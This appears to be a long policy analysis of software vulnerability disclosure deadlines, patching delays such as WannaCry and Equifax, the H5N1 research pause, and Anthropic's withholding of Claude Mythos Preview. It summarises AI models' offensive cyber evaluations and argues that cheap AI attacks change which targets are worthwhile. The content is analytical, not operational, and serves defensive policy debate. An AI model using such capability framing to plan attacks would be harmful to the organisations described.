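In both cases the companies at least wanted a repair. A vendor that hears of a flaw privately may prefer to delay the repair, since programmers who are writing a patch can't work on something that sells. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep the flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch.

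The vendor pays the full cost of patching faster, but its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks, so without a deadline it patches later than would be best for everyone overall. A deadline after which the flaw is published pushes the vendor to patch sooner, because publication brings more attacks, which also hurt the vendor. If the deadline is too short, though, the vendor misses it and users face a public flaw with no patch, so the best deadline lies somewhere between that and unlimited time.

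Suppose a patch that takes *T* days costs the vendor $36 million divided by *T*, so a 60-day patch costs $600,000 and a 20-day patch costs $1.8 million. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know of it do $10,000 of damage a day. Once it is public, attackers do $200,000 of damage a day until the patch comes out. The vendor bears one ninth of all damage, through lost business. These invented numbers reproduce each of the model's results.

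| Deadline | Patch released on day | Cost of the patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 60 days | 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 20 days | 40 | $0.9 million | $4.2 million | $5.1 million |

With no deadline, the vendor waits until day 180, when its own costs are lowest. The total cost to everyone is lowest at day 60, and a 60-day deadline gets the vendor to finish then. With a 20-day deadline, the vendor still takes until day 40, because even its share of the damage from a public flaw isn't enough to justify a faster patch. Users then spend 20 days with a public, unpatched flaw, which is much worse than the result with no deadline.

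### The 90-day norm

For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Project Zero said that many fixes took over six months and some never came, so it set a 90-day deadline. Yahoo also allowed 90 days, while the Zero Day Initiative, a flaw-reporting program then at HP, allowed 120.

From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch if the vendor met that deadline, and on day 90 if it didn't. A vendor that promised a patch within the next 14 days could get a grace period. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days, plus three days' grace.

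Google extended the deadline further in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Spectre and Meltdown received the longest extension. Four others were for flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, and those flaws stayed secret for 136 to 174 days. Another four were for flaws that attackers were already using.

By July 2025, vendors had patched 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in Project Zero's count before the deadline or within the grace period, but that figure doesn't show how many they would have patched without a deadline. The share patched within the first 90 days has hardly changed. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened* reported in 2015 that it was 85% among the first 154 repaired flaws, and it has been about 85% for all the flaws covered by the grace-period rules since then.

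Comparisons over time are more useful. Project Zero compared reports on the same product over seven years and found that one vendor's responses had become 40% faster. It also found that another vendor had doubled how often it released security updates. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that the Zero Day Initiative studied nine years of its own data and found that vendors patched faster in response to deadlines. The Initiative then cut its own deadline from 180 days to 120.

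This evidence probably shows that deadlines speed up the patches they apply to. But all of it comes from organisations that set deadlines, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Vendors may also have gained some of the speed by delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, which would leave users less safe if the other flaws were more serious.

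### Do deadlines punish the wrong people?

When a vendor misses its deadline, the researchers publish a flaw that users cannot fix. Those users did not cause the delay and usually could not have prevented it. Microsoft, which has long objected to fixed deadlines, argued that faster is not always better.

Project Zero replied that publishing a few unpatched flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports typically describe only one part of a complete attack, so attackers need a lot of skill and work to build the rest, and those who can do that can usually find another way in without the report. Patches also tended to arrive soon after the missed deadline, and all users benefited as vendors got used to fixing flaws faster. Google (2015) added that advanced attackers often already know of a flaw in an important product when its researchers find it, so keeping the flaw secret may not protect users.

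Google's answer was reasonable when building attacks was expensive. It is weaker now that an open-weight model can do the work cheaply, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. A full description of an unpatched flaw gives such a model at least as much help, and many of the people who could use it could not have found another way in. When a vendor is late with a patch, its users therefore have more to lose from publication than they did when Google first gave this answer.

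AI has also made it more likely that someone else will find a flaw while it is being kept secret, so secrecy protects users less than it used to. Keeping a flaw secret and publishing it have both become more dangerous, and which is worse depends on how soon the vendor can produce a patch.

### Shorter deadlines for flaws in the age of AI

In the first of its recent changes, Project Zero tried to speed up cooperation without publishing the flaw. From July 29, 2025, it announced each report within a week, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline date, but gave no technical details. Companies that build another vendor's code into their own products could then ask about a coming patch and prepare for it. Project Zero had argued that such an announcement gives attackers nothing useful, because all complex software has flaws. Madhavapeddy's experience a year later makes that argument harder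 to rely on, although his agents had a better hint than a product name.

Project Zero went much further on November 13, 2026, when Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that it now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a patch. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Flaws under attack remain on a separate timetable, and Google may still make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown.

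Silvanovich cites the growing risk of rediscovery and argues that waiting 30 days after a patch now creates "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves too little time to negotiate over each one.

The new policy also ends the 14-day grace period. By July 2025, the grace-period rules had covered 1,927 flaws. Vendors patched 238 of these during the extra days, and only 60 became public without a patch. If vendors had worked at the same speed without the grace period, the share published before a patch would have risen from 3% to about 15%. Vendors will presumably work faster if they know there is no grace period, so the real figure should be lower.

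Vendors told Google that cutting the deadline immediately could leave users with publicly known flaws while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that they might neglect more serious flaws reported by other people, or decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, which is why the deadline falls in steps.

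The invented vendor from the deadline model shows why the steps matter. If attackers with AI did four times as much damage while the flaw was secret, the best date for a patch would move from day 60 to day 30. But with a 30-day deadline, the vendor would still take until day 40 because its own costs haven't changed. It would meet the deadline only if patches became about 45% cheaper to produce. AI can help write patches, but vendors still have to test them, and volunteer projects may have nobody free to do that.

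Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, a pause that Google has just abandoned as pointless. Anthropic also gives vendors longer to fix less serious flaws. Severity affects how much harm attackers can do, and a vendor with too many repairs has to put some of them first, although Silvanovich correctly argues that severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

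Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a 14-day extension for a vendor that is making progress. In November 2026, Anthropic still hadn't published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Vendors that expect such leniency have less reason to hurry. But publishing the flaws at 90 days would have exposed users whose maintainers were already overloaded. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of only 629 patches.

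Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, to avoid adding to the overload. The deadline for each flaw starts only when Anthropic reports it, which can be long after Anthropic found it. Until then, the maintainer can't begin to repair the flaw because they don't know about it, while an attacker with a similar model can find it.

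## Is there a defence ready to install?

Even when a vendor meets its deadline, the patch protects only the computers that have it. For any flaw, a defender may have installed a fix, have one available but not installed, or have none to install. The value of extra time differs in each case.

Suppose a clinic has 600 computers and its technicians can patch 100 a week. If an attack came in four weeks, 200 computers would still be unpatched. Delaying the attack by two weeks would protect those 200, and any further delay would add nothing. If the technicians never start patching, the delay would protect none. If nobody has written a patch yet and programmers have a one in ten chance of producing one each month, a month's delay gives the clinic only a one in ten chance of having a patch to install.

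A delay is most useful when the remaining work is known and finite, as with the clinic's last 200 computers. The technicians can then say how much time they need and how they will use it.

### WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the official audit of the damage to Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

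WannaCry spread through EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had kept secret for years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts that outside hackers obtained it and the NSA had to warn Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, about a month before a working exploit became public and two months before WannaCry.

The NSA's secrecy may have kept criminals from using the flaw in those years, but it did nothing to prepare Windows users, because Microsoft could not repair a flaw it didn't know about. The two months after Microsoft released the patch were much more useful. On March 17 and again on April 28, NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, told hospitals to install it. A hospital that acted on the first alert had 56 days to do so before the WannaCry attack.

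Many did not act. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, for example because they shut down their own systems as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices.

The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and at least 139 patients had urgent referrals for possible cancer cancelled. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS body reported harm to a patient or paid the ransom. That evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

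All of the infected organisations had Windows computers without the patch. Most of these ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, an older system that Microsoft no longer updated. This included some medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves.

| NHS computers | Fix available before the attack? | What another month would have done |
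|---|---|---|
| Windows 7 with the patch | Yes, and installed | Nothing, because they were already safe |
| Windows 7 without the patch | Yes, but not installed | Protected those that technicians patched in that month |
| Windows XP | No | Nothing, unless the hospital replaced or isolated them |

Microsoft could patch Windows XP, but it did so only in an emergency, releasing the fix immediately after the attack.

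### What another month buys

An extra month would have protected a hospital that planned to install the patch in late May, but it would probably have done little for one that had ignored two alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The health department did not know which trusts had followed the alerts. According to the National Audit Office, trusts tended to overestimate how ready they were, so many may not have realised they needed the extra time.

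Patching went quickly once people treated it as urgent. By Sunday evening, two days after the attack began, 44% of general practices had the necessary patches, although some may have installed them earlier. In the previous eight weeks, many organisations had lacked a reason to hurry or someone with the authority to insist.

In March 2017, the credit reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. It finished patching within days, but its staff had missed an old application that still used the flawed version. Attackers got in on May 13 and eventually took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax noticed strange traffic and shut the application down on July 30, 146 days after the flaw was announced.

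More time before the attack would not have helped Equifax unless somebody had found the one forgotten application that still needed patching. An internal audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory of the company's equipment and automatic patching, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations.

Larger samples show the same diminishing returns. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) covers more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys for flaws that CISA lists because attackers are already using them. In 2025, 35% of the affected copies were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and 9% had no prospect of being repaired soon.

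Suppose the 9% are never repaired, and organisations repair the same share of the other open copies every 28 days, leaving 35% of all copies open on day 28. About 16% would then be open on day 56, 11% on day 84 and just under 10% on day 112. A second month of delay would protect nearly one copy in five, a third about one in twenty and a fourth hardly any. Patching of the DNS flaw in 2008 levelled off similarly.

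### How fast do organisations patch now?

Patching became slower in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so the workload has probably grown since.

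Other estimates are worse. Using data from February 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's estimated that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were using and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). In a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). These companies often look after other organisations' computers, so their delays can affect many customers.

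Even a routine Windows update takes time to spread through large organisations. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the business devices in a Microsoft sample had installed an update two weeks after its release.

These figures differ partly because Qualys counts each affected copy separately, while Verizon's figures are for complete fixes. By Qualys's count, organisations fixed about two thirds of affected copies within 28 days. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 computers in a week and forgets the other ten looks fast by Qualys's measure and slow by Verizon's. Verizon's is closer to what matters to an attacker, who may need only one unpatched computer.

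### When the work keeps growing

WannaCry's victims needed only one patch. In November 2026, by contrast, Microsoft released fixes for roughly 1,093 flaws, the second month in a row above 1,000, according to myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026). One Windows update can repair hundreds of flaws, so organisations have fewer updates to install than flaws to fix. But they still have to test each update, and they use many products besides Windows.

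A delay is worth much less when new repairs arrive faster than people can do them. Suppose a team has 400 repairs waiting and can do 100 a week. If 60 new ones arrive each week, the team catches up in ten weeks. If 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a week, so a month's delay leaves 80 more repairs waiting. The delay can still help if the team knows which flaws attackers will use first and repairs those.

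The organisations in the Qualys records look more like the second team. The number of affected copies rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organisations repaired more of them in 2025 than ever before, but the typical repair still took nine days from detection. Abbasi concludes that manual repair can't keep up and that organisations need to automate it. Qualys sells tools for automatic repair, but the growth in the workload is hard to dispute.

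Some equipment can't be patched until long after a flaw is public, if at all. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal secrets from servers. The repair was simple, and many website owners installed it quickly. But manufacturers had also built OpenSSL into firewalls and industrial control systems. Their customers had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to test and release its own update, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got one.

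The 9% of copies with no near-term prospect of repair amount to about 47 million. These presumably include equipment that nobody can update and equipment that nobody has got round to updating. Another six months might help with the neglected equipment. A hospital with a scanner that has no available update would have to use the time to replace it or cut it off from the network.

### Organisations that relied on being poor targets

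Many organisations have patched slowly for years without suffering a serious attack. In August 2025, Murphy and Stone explained why these organisations had avoided one and argued that they would not keep doing so. These "trailing-edge" organisations, as Murphy and Stone call them, depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

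Murphy and Stone argue that such organisations survived because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble. Attacks required skilled people, who were scarce and could often earn a good living legally, and attackers risked arrest.

Suppose a criminal can get $4,000 from a dental practice and one attempt in ten succeeds. An attempt is worth $400 on average. If each attempt takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, the criminal will look for a richer victim. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, the practice becomes a worthwhile target even though its defences haven't changed.

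AI could also let people with little training carry out attacks, and make attackers harder to identify. Murphy and Stone expect it to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks, and the experiments with Firefox fixes have since shown that it can. Trailing-edge organisations would therefore have to become faster than today's best defenders while facing far more attackers.

WannaCry gives the argument some support. The NHS was not its specific target. The program spread from computer to computer by itself, so reaching another victim took the attackers almost no effort, and being an unattractive target gave no protection. Murphy and Stone treat self-spreading programs as an exception to the old economics of hacking. If AI agents can choose victims and adapt to each one with little effort, more attacks will resemble WannaCry in this respect.

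Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Computer Weekly that most attackers look for weaknesses and don't care about size, though many owners assume their business is too small to interest criminals. If he is right, some small firms were already targets, and cheap attacks will make less difference than Murphy and Stone expect. Moody's is closer to Murphy and Stone's view. It expects AI to make small and mid-sized companies more worthwhile targets, but found no publicly documented criminal campaign on the scale of what AI agents had done in developers' own tests.

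Some trailing-edge organisations are large. Equifax was one of them, and the 34 infected NHS trusts tended to have more staff than average. In a survey of 1,300 security leaders by the software company Chainguard, 66% of those at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with less than $250 million (The IT Nerd, 2026, *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*).

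The large companies mostly blamed operational disruption and competing business priorities, while the small ones had trouble testing patches. The small companies may not be as far ahead as they appear, because a company without a list of its software can't knowingly leave much of it unpatched. Chainguard sells software with fewer known flaws, so it benefits from concern about patching.

AI will help defenders too. It could keep the inventory that Equifax lacked, and customers of large software companies will benefit when those companies find and repair more flaws. But Murphy and Stone point out that writing the patch is rarely the step that delays protection. Each organisation has its own mixture of old systems, and fitting new tools to them takes money and staff that trailing-edge organisations don't have.

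Their argument also suggests that a successful delay can encourage complacency. These organisations usually spend more on security only after an attack. If a developer holds back an AI model and nothing bad happens for a year, managers at these organisations may conclude that they were right not to spend the money. When attacks do increase, many organisations will want to hire the same few specialists at once, and modernising their systems may take years. A delay would help these organisations more if a regulator, insurer or large customer made them improve their security during it.

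### Protection that does not need a patch

An organisation can prepare for an attack without knowing which flaw it will use. The National Audit Office found that managing the firewalls between NHS organisations and the internet would have kept WannaCry out, even if the computers behind them were unpatched. A firewall blocks connections that an organisation doesn't need. WannaCry exploited the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, which outsiders have no reason to reach.

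Hospitals could also have protected their Windows XP scanners by isolating them from the rest of the network. Dividing a network limits the damage when an attacker gets in. If 1,000 computers can all share files, one infected computer can reach the other 999. Dividing them into 20 groups of 50 and blocking file sharing between groups reduces that number to 49.

Isolation disrupts work, because staff may have to carry scan results by hand. It is much easier to plan in advance than to improvise. During WannaCry, some uninfected trusts shut down their email and other systems because they had no timely central advice, and staff went back to pen and paper. National bodies then struggled to reach them.

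Multifactor authentication stops a thief who has only a user's password, because logging in also requires something else, such as a code from a phone. It would not have stopped WannaCry, which needed no password. But attackers got in with stolen or weak credentials in 13% of the breaches Verizon studied, and through software flaws in 31%. An organisation that strengthens its logins has fewer ways in to worry about while it installs patches.

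Organisations are slow to do even this. Only 40% of businesses in the British survey used two-factor logins. Verizon examined outside suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, and only 23% had fully fixed the problem. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half the cases.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme asks small firms for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over who has access, and defences against malicious software. Only the updates depend on someone having written a patch. Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec recommends organisations assume they won't be able to patch every flaw before attackers exploit it.

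None of these measures requires an advanced AI model, so organisations can take them even while a developer withholds its model from everyone. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within months. It also recommends money and technical help for small firms, open-source projects and local utilities, which often depend on old industrial equipment.

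### The pause on H5N1 research

Virologists have also used a delay to prepare for a danger, but they had no patch to install. H5N1, a bird flu virus, had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

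Fouchier's team produced its version with as few as five mutations. Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus. The ferrets that caught either virus through the air survived, and nobody knew how either would behave in people. Even so, in December 2011 a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

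On January 20, 2012, thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. They agreed not to create H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with the ones that already did. They would keep studying viruses found in nature.

The pause delayed new experiments for longer than it delayed the existing results. The advisory board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and *Nature* and *Science* published them in May and June. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies could then look for the same mutations in birds. By June, seven months before the pause ended, anyone with the necessary skill could read how the two teams had done their experiments.

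New rules did come out during the year. In March 2012 the American government ordered its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins for possible misuse. In July the World Health Organization issued safety guidance for laboratories that studied how H5N1 spreads. When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they said work should resume only in countries that had decided the conditions for it, which the United States had not yet done. The next month its health department published a framework that required a special review before the department would fund such experiments, including whether a safer method could answer the same question.

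These rules could reduce the chance that a dangerous virus would escape from a laboratory or that somebody would make one without good reason, but they could not make anyone immune. The pause also had no effect on mutations in wild birds, and Kawaoka argued early in 2012 that this made the research urgent.

Microsoft can write one patch, copy it at almost no cost and send it to millions of identical programs. A flu vaccine, by contrast, has to match the virus reasonably well, so manufacturers can't be sure which vaccine to make until they know which strain is spreading. In April 2009, scientists identified a new pandemic flu. Most flu vaccine was then grown in chicken eggs, which took about six months, and the first American doses arrived in October, only weeks before infections peaked.

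Health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. The United States licensed an H5N1 vaccine in 2007, but it required two large doses, and fewer than half of the trial participants who received them developed the antibody level its makers were aiming for. Giving 300 million people two doses each, at 10 million injections a week, would take 60 weeks. Some people would refuse, immunity would fade, and the virus would keep changing.

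Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about carrying conclusions from software to other fields applies here. A longer pause could have postponed the risk from laboratories, but the population would still not have been safe when the pause ended. Some precautions work against many viruses, much as firewalls work against many exploits. Hospitals can improve their ventilation and store masks before anyone knows which strain will spread. These measures reduce infections, but most people would still have no immunity when the virus arrived.

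## What did holding back Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview to give software makers time to repair flaws in their products. Software makers can repair most flaws once they know of them, so they are in a better position than the public was when virologists ended their pause on H5N1 research. Most people still had no immunity to the virus at that point.

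### Who got the model and why

Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

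Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners through Project Glasswing and counted itself as the twelfth. The 11 were cloud and software companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), device and chip makers (Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom), network and security companies (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

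Anthropic reasoned that other developers, some perhaps less careful, would soon have similar models. It wanted the most widely used software repaired before then. It also needed time to develop safeguards that would block dangerous requests, and in May it said that no company yet had strong enough safeguards.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would get access. Many of them supply power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, and the enlarged programme still covered very few of them.

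### How big was the jump in ability?

Keeping a model from attackers achieves little if they can already do the same things with another one. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

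The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated company had no staff or software defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

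Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because some early tests used an older version of Mythos Preview and others were too easy to show a difference.

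The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic's credits had paid for far more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. Mythos Preview reported five flaws as confirmed in curl, whose developers had already used several AI tools. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

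Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages for defenders were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real, which saves people time.

If Epoch AI is right, withholding the model denied more to attackers than to defenders without access. Attackers couldn't use it to write exploits, the ability that had improved most, while defenders could still find many flaws with public models. This favours a delay, though attackers can also find flaws with public models and write the exploits themselves.

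### Companies repairing their own code

Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single release of its browser, Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

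Mozilla could do this quickly because it controls the whole process. Its staff can run the model, ask the programmer who knows the code whether a finding is real, write a patch and put it in the next update. An outsider who finds a flaw has to write a report that a stranger will believe, find the right person to send it to and wait.

Companies also made fast repairs when they used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, customers used the model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process.

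The counts may include many small problems, so they do not prove that Claude Security made customers much safer. But they suggest that the speed of repair depended more on who owned the code than on access to the withheld model.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself and published what happened to its findings. The table combines its counts for May 22 with those it published on November 2. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle recorded some of the May counts from Anthropic's dashboard on May 23.

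| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Flaws that reviewers confirmed | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

The stages after the review include reports that skipped it. Of the 5,087 reports, one of six outside security firms had reviewed 1,862. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, often because the maintainers had asked for everything, and some of these may be false alarms.

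The first bottleneck is checking the findings. Someone at a security firm has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. By November people had reviewed about 17% of the findings. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but reported only 1,862. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says it had not yet had the capacity to report many others.

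Maintainers are the second bottleneck. They had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May 22 and 12% by November 2. Between those dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. They may never patch some of these, because the report is wrong or the flaw is in code that nobody can reach.

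In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much to do. By November, maintainers had had the first 1,596 reports for at least 164 days, so the first reason no longer applied to those reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers had patched only 39% of it. The true maximum could be higher, because Anthropic later stopped counting reports that turned out to be duplicates.

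November 2 was also 209 days after the launch, more than the 168 days recommended in Landolt and colleagues' game for a defender with two flaws.

### Why maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic's November reports average between seven and eight per project. A single volunteer handling them one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks, longer than the usual 90-day deadline. Popular projects receive far more reports than the average from Anthropic, and many other people send them reports too.

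On October 8 Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects, sorting through the findings themselves. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. This eased the first bottleneck by moving the checking to the maintainers, who were the second bottleneck.

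A maintainer who knows the code may be able to judge a report faster than an outside firm can, but false alarms still take time. In November Stenberg said that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34 of them. Of those 34, his team had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, and it had yet to assess the other nine. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because it gets so many from all sources.

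Careful checking might help more than slower reporting. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a much smaller AI search for flaws, run by Cornelißen's own organisation. The organisation reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a demonstration the maintainer could repeat, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's average. The comparison is rough, since these flaws may be easier to fix or the projects less busy, but it suggests that the number of reports is only part of the problem.

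In August, Anthropic made the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, available in Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). One of the fund's three purposes is to patch flaws in widely used projects. However, TNW (2026) reports that the fund consists of credits. A maintainer can use credits to have a model draft a patch, but not to pay someone to review it.

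### How sceptics read the same figures

The security company VulnCheck has been the programme's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. In the two months before November 2, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

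These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of coded entries for flaws the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger labels 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's main count of patches is 629. Cornelißen points out that the larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. In September, Garrity (2026) gave the main count as 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The main count has since risen by 208, while the number of ledger entries labeled "fixed" has risen by 15. Maintainers were still patching, though slowly, whereas VulnCheck's table suggests they had nearly stopped.

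VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real. Anthropic's definition is generous because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The figure also covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed, so it cannot be applied to the other 83%. The rate at which maintainers accept reports would better measure how useful the reports are.

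Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Garrity found that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. This weakens the claim that better judgement of severity was one of Mythos Preview's main advantages, although the ledger covers several Claude models and maintainers have rated few of the flaws in it.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. The public lost nothing from the wait in these cases, but attackers could have found the same flaws. VulnCheck had warned in June that adversaries might exploit some of the findings before Anthropic got to them. By November, more than 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly, though many are probably not real vulnerabilities.

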